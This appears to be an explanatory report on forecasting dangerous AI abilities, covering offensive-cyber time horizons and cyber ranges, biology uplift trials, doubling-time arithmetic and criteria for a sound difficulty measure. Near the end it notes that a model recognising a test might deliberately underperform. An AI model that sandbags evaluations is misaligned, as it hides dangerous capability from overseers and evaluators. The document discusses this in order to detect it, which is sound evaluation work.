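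A 2026 study by the research firm Lyptus, with ten professional security experts, found a horizon of about three hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter standard of 80% success. Its estimates went out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models AISI tested soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of both trends.

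AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower one. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a precise horizon, and AISI had timed few people on them, but a forecast using either rate would have been more than a year late.

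AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. According to an unattributed summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning one model's failures with 10 million tokens instead of two million raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. Some of it may come from giving the model a second try at the tasks it had failed.

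AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must work through in stages. One has 32 steps, and testers can count how many a model completes even when it doesn't reach the end. GPT-5.5 finished this range in three of ten attempts. The latest version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, and also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

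The ranges are closer to real attacks than short puzzles are, but the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access. These results don't show how well the model would do against a company whose staff notice the first failed attempt and respond.

Software tools can also change how hard a task is for the person using them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that people found very difficult, even with eight hours to work on them, in tests with chatbots from August 2025. Users with no expertise can now solve all these challenges with an AI agent. RAND adds that such tests cover only attack, so they leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

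### Biology

Answering questions correctly is only part of doing biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI adds in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

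Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with only nine successes the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI making success anything from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models were useful for step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong answers when a task needed exact genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

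The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. The one exception was a long-form virology test, where novices did about equally well with and without AI.

The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't precisely measure how much harder laboratory work is. But anyone forecasting the laboratory results from computer tests alone would probably have expected a much larger effect. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it can't show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

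### From 27 hours to 160

Suppose that a dangerous project would take one skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Starting from Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon) = 3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) = 9.2 months.

If the estimate of difficulty is wrong by a factor of k, the forecast date moves by 3.6 × log₂(k) months. A factor of four is two doublings, so it moves the date by 7.2 months.

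| Actual length of the project | Doublings needed | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.6 | 2 | January 2027 |
| 160 hours | 2.6 | 9 | August 2027 |
| 640 hours | 4.6 | 16 | April 2028 |

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares METR's usual software tasks with ones whose results are easy to check. Its author had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on the easily checked tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. The estimate was off by a factor of five, equivalent to more than eight months of progress at the current pace.

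The calculation assumes the doubling time stays constant. With the seven-month doubling time METR measured in 2025, the same wait would be 18 months. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the wait could be shorter than nine months, and a deliberate pause would make it longer. Mistakes about difficulty also shift the forecast more when progress is slower. With a seven-month doubling time, misjudging difficulty by a factor of four shifts it by 14 months.

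It also assumes that the project resembles METR's software tasks. METR estimates that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. If both kinds of work improve at the same rate, AI would be able to do a project of that kind 19 to 24 months later. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add another seven to nine months, based on the four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons in METR's early data.

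Finally, it treats the project as one indivisible job. Cotra points out that very few months-long tasks are indivisible. People usually split them among a team, so a colleague of hers at METR suggested that the calendar time a large team needs may measure difficulty better than the hours one person would need alone.

If the 160-hour project splits cleanly into four parts of 40 hours, agents could be ready in two months instead of nine. But they would complete all four parts on the first attempt only 6% of the time, so splitting the work helps mainly when someone can check each part and have the agents redo the failures. Writing instructions clear enough for separate workers is also a long task. Cotra guesses that writing them might take two months for a six-month project.

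### Two opposite mistakes

Evidence from robots and the laboratory trial gives some support to the view that the real world is too complex for AI, but it doesn't show how long that obstacle will last, so it is a mistake to assume that it is permanent. The hacking challenges that RAND describes were out of reach for novices in August 2025 and within reach about a year later. An organisation that took the earlier result as a lasting limit would have lost the time it needed to fix its systems. Citing Hong and colleagues' trial as proof that AI can't help with dangerous biology is the same mistake, since the trial tested particular models and found signs of a benefit.

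The opposite mistake is to treat success on enormous formal problems as evidence that a system is ready for messy work. Most projects lack the exact feedback that a proof checker gives. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. A forecaster who applied a horizon from Redwood Research's easily checked tasks to METR's usual ones would overestimate the horizon by a factor of 20, making the forecast nearly 16 months too early.

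This second mistake also does harm. Strict controls on a model that poses little danger keep useful tools from researchers and defenders, and repeated false alarms make people less likely to act on a real one. A late warning is usually worse than a false alarm when the harm is severe and defences such as vaccines take a long time to build. It matters less when a company can withdraw a model within hours. So forecasters should give more than a median date, because someone who needs nine months to prepare has to know how likely the capability is to arrive within three.

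### What a useful measure would have to do

Researchers would have to choose the tasks, the required success rate and the scoring rules before seeing the results. Otherwise they can't tell whether a forecast was wrong or what it measured has changed, as with Cotra's two forecasts for 2026. When the tasks become too easy, testers can run the old and new sets on the same models to link the two scales. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that its trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

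The tasks have to be safe substitutes for the real ones. A good substitute keeps whatever makes the real task hard, such as slow feedback, hands-on skill or an opponent who responds, and leaves out whatever makes it harmful. AISI's ranges keep the long sequence of steps but so far leave out the defenders, though AISI says it is adding them.

The measure should also predict results that nobody used to build it. Before a new model comes out, researchers could use the measure to estimate the model's probability of success on each of 50 unseen tasks, then score the estimates against the results, commonly by average squared error. Assigning 50% to every task gives an error of 0.25. Assigning 80% to every task the model completes and 20% to every one it fails gives an error of 0.04. If a difficulty measure doesn't predict results better than the model's average success rate on tasks of the relevant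 kind, it adds nothing to the forecast.

Testers also need to report the tools and budget used to get each result. A single horizon for "GPT-5.3 Codex" means little if using five times as many tokens can more than triple it. Testers could plot success against spending and state how much they expect a real attacker to spend.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. If it does badly, the task looks harder than it is, and more runs of the same test won't correct the error. Testers can compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. They can also train a copy to do well on the stand-in tasks and see whether its score rises sharply.

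### Why direct testing should come first

Even a measure that met all these conditions would probably not work for every danger. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no good scale. On a proper scale, one more unit would always mean the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores and similar measures track something related to capability, but the same increase can reflect different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder between 2 and 30 minutes.

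Lewis's argument still allows for narrower measurements. A test can clearly show whether a model can get through a particular simulated network within a given budget, and it doesn't require a general scale. That kind of result should count for more than an extrapolated horizon when deciding whether to release a model. A difficulty measure is more useful for planning, because direct tests can only detect abilities that a model already has.

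Direct evidence can be hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the pace of research from evidence inside the company instead of from a benchmark. It estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The new forecasts for 2027 therefore depend on an estimate that almost nobody else can check.

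Evaluators can still use trends to schedule direct tests. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons triple in about six months, so a test every six months could miss most of the approach to a threshold. A developer that needs seven months to prepare safeguards would have to start when a model's horizon reaches a quarter of the dangerous level, and earlier still to allow for jumps like the one AISI saw in spring 2026.
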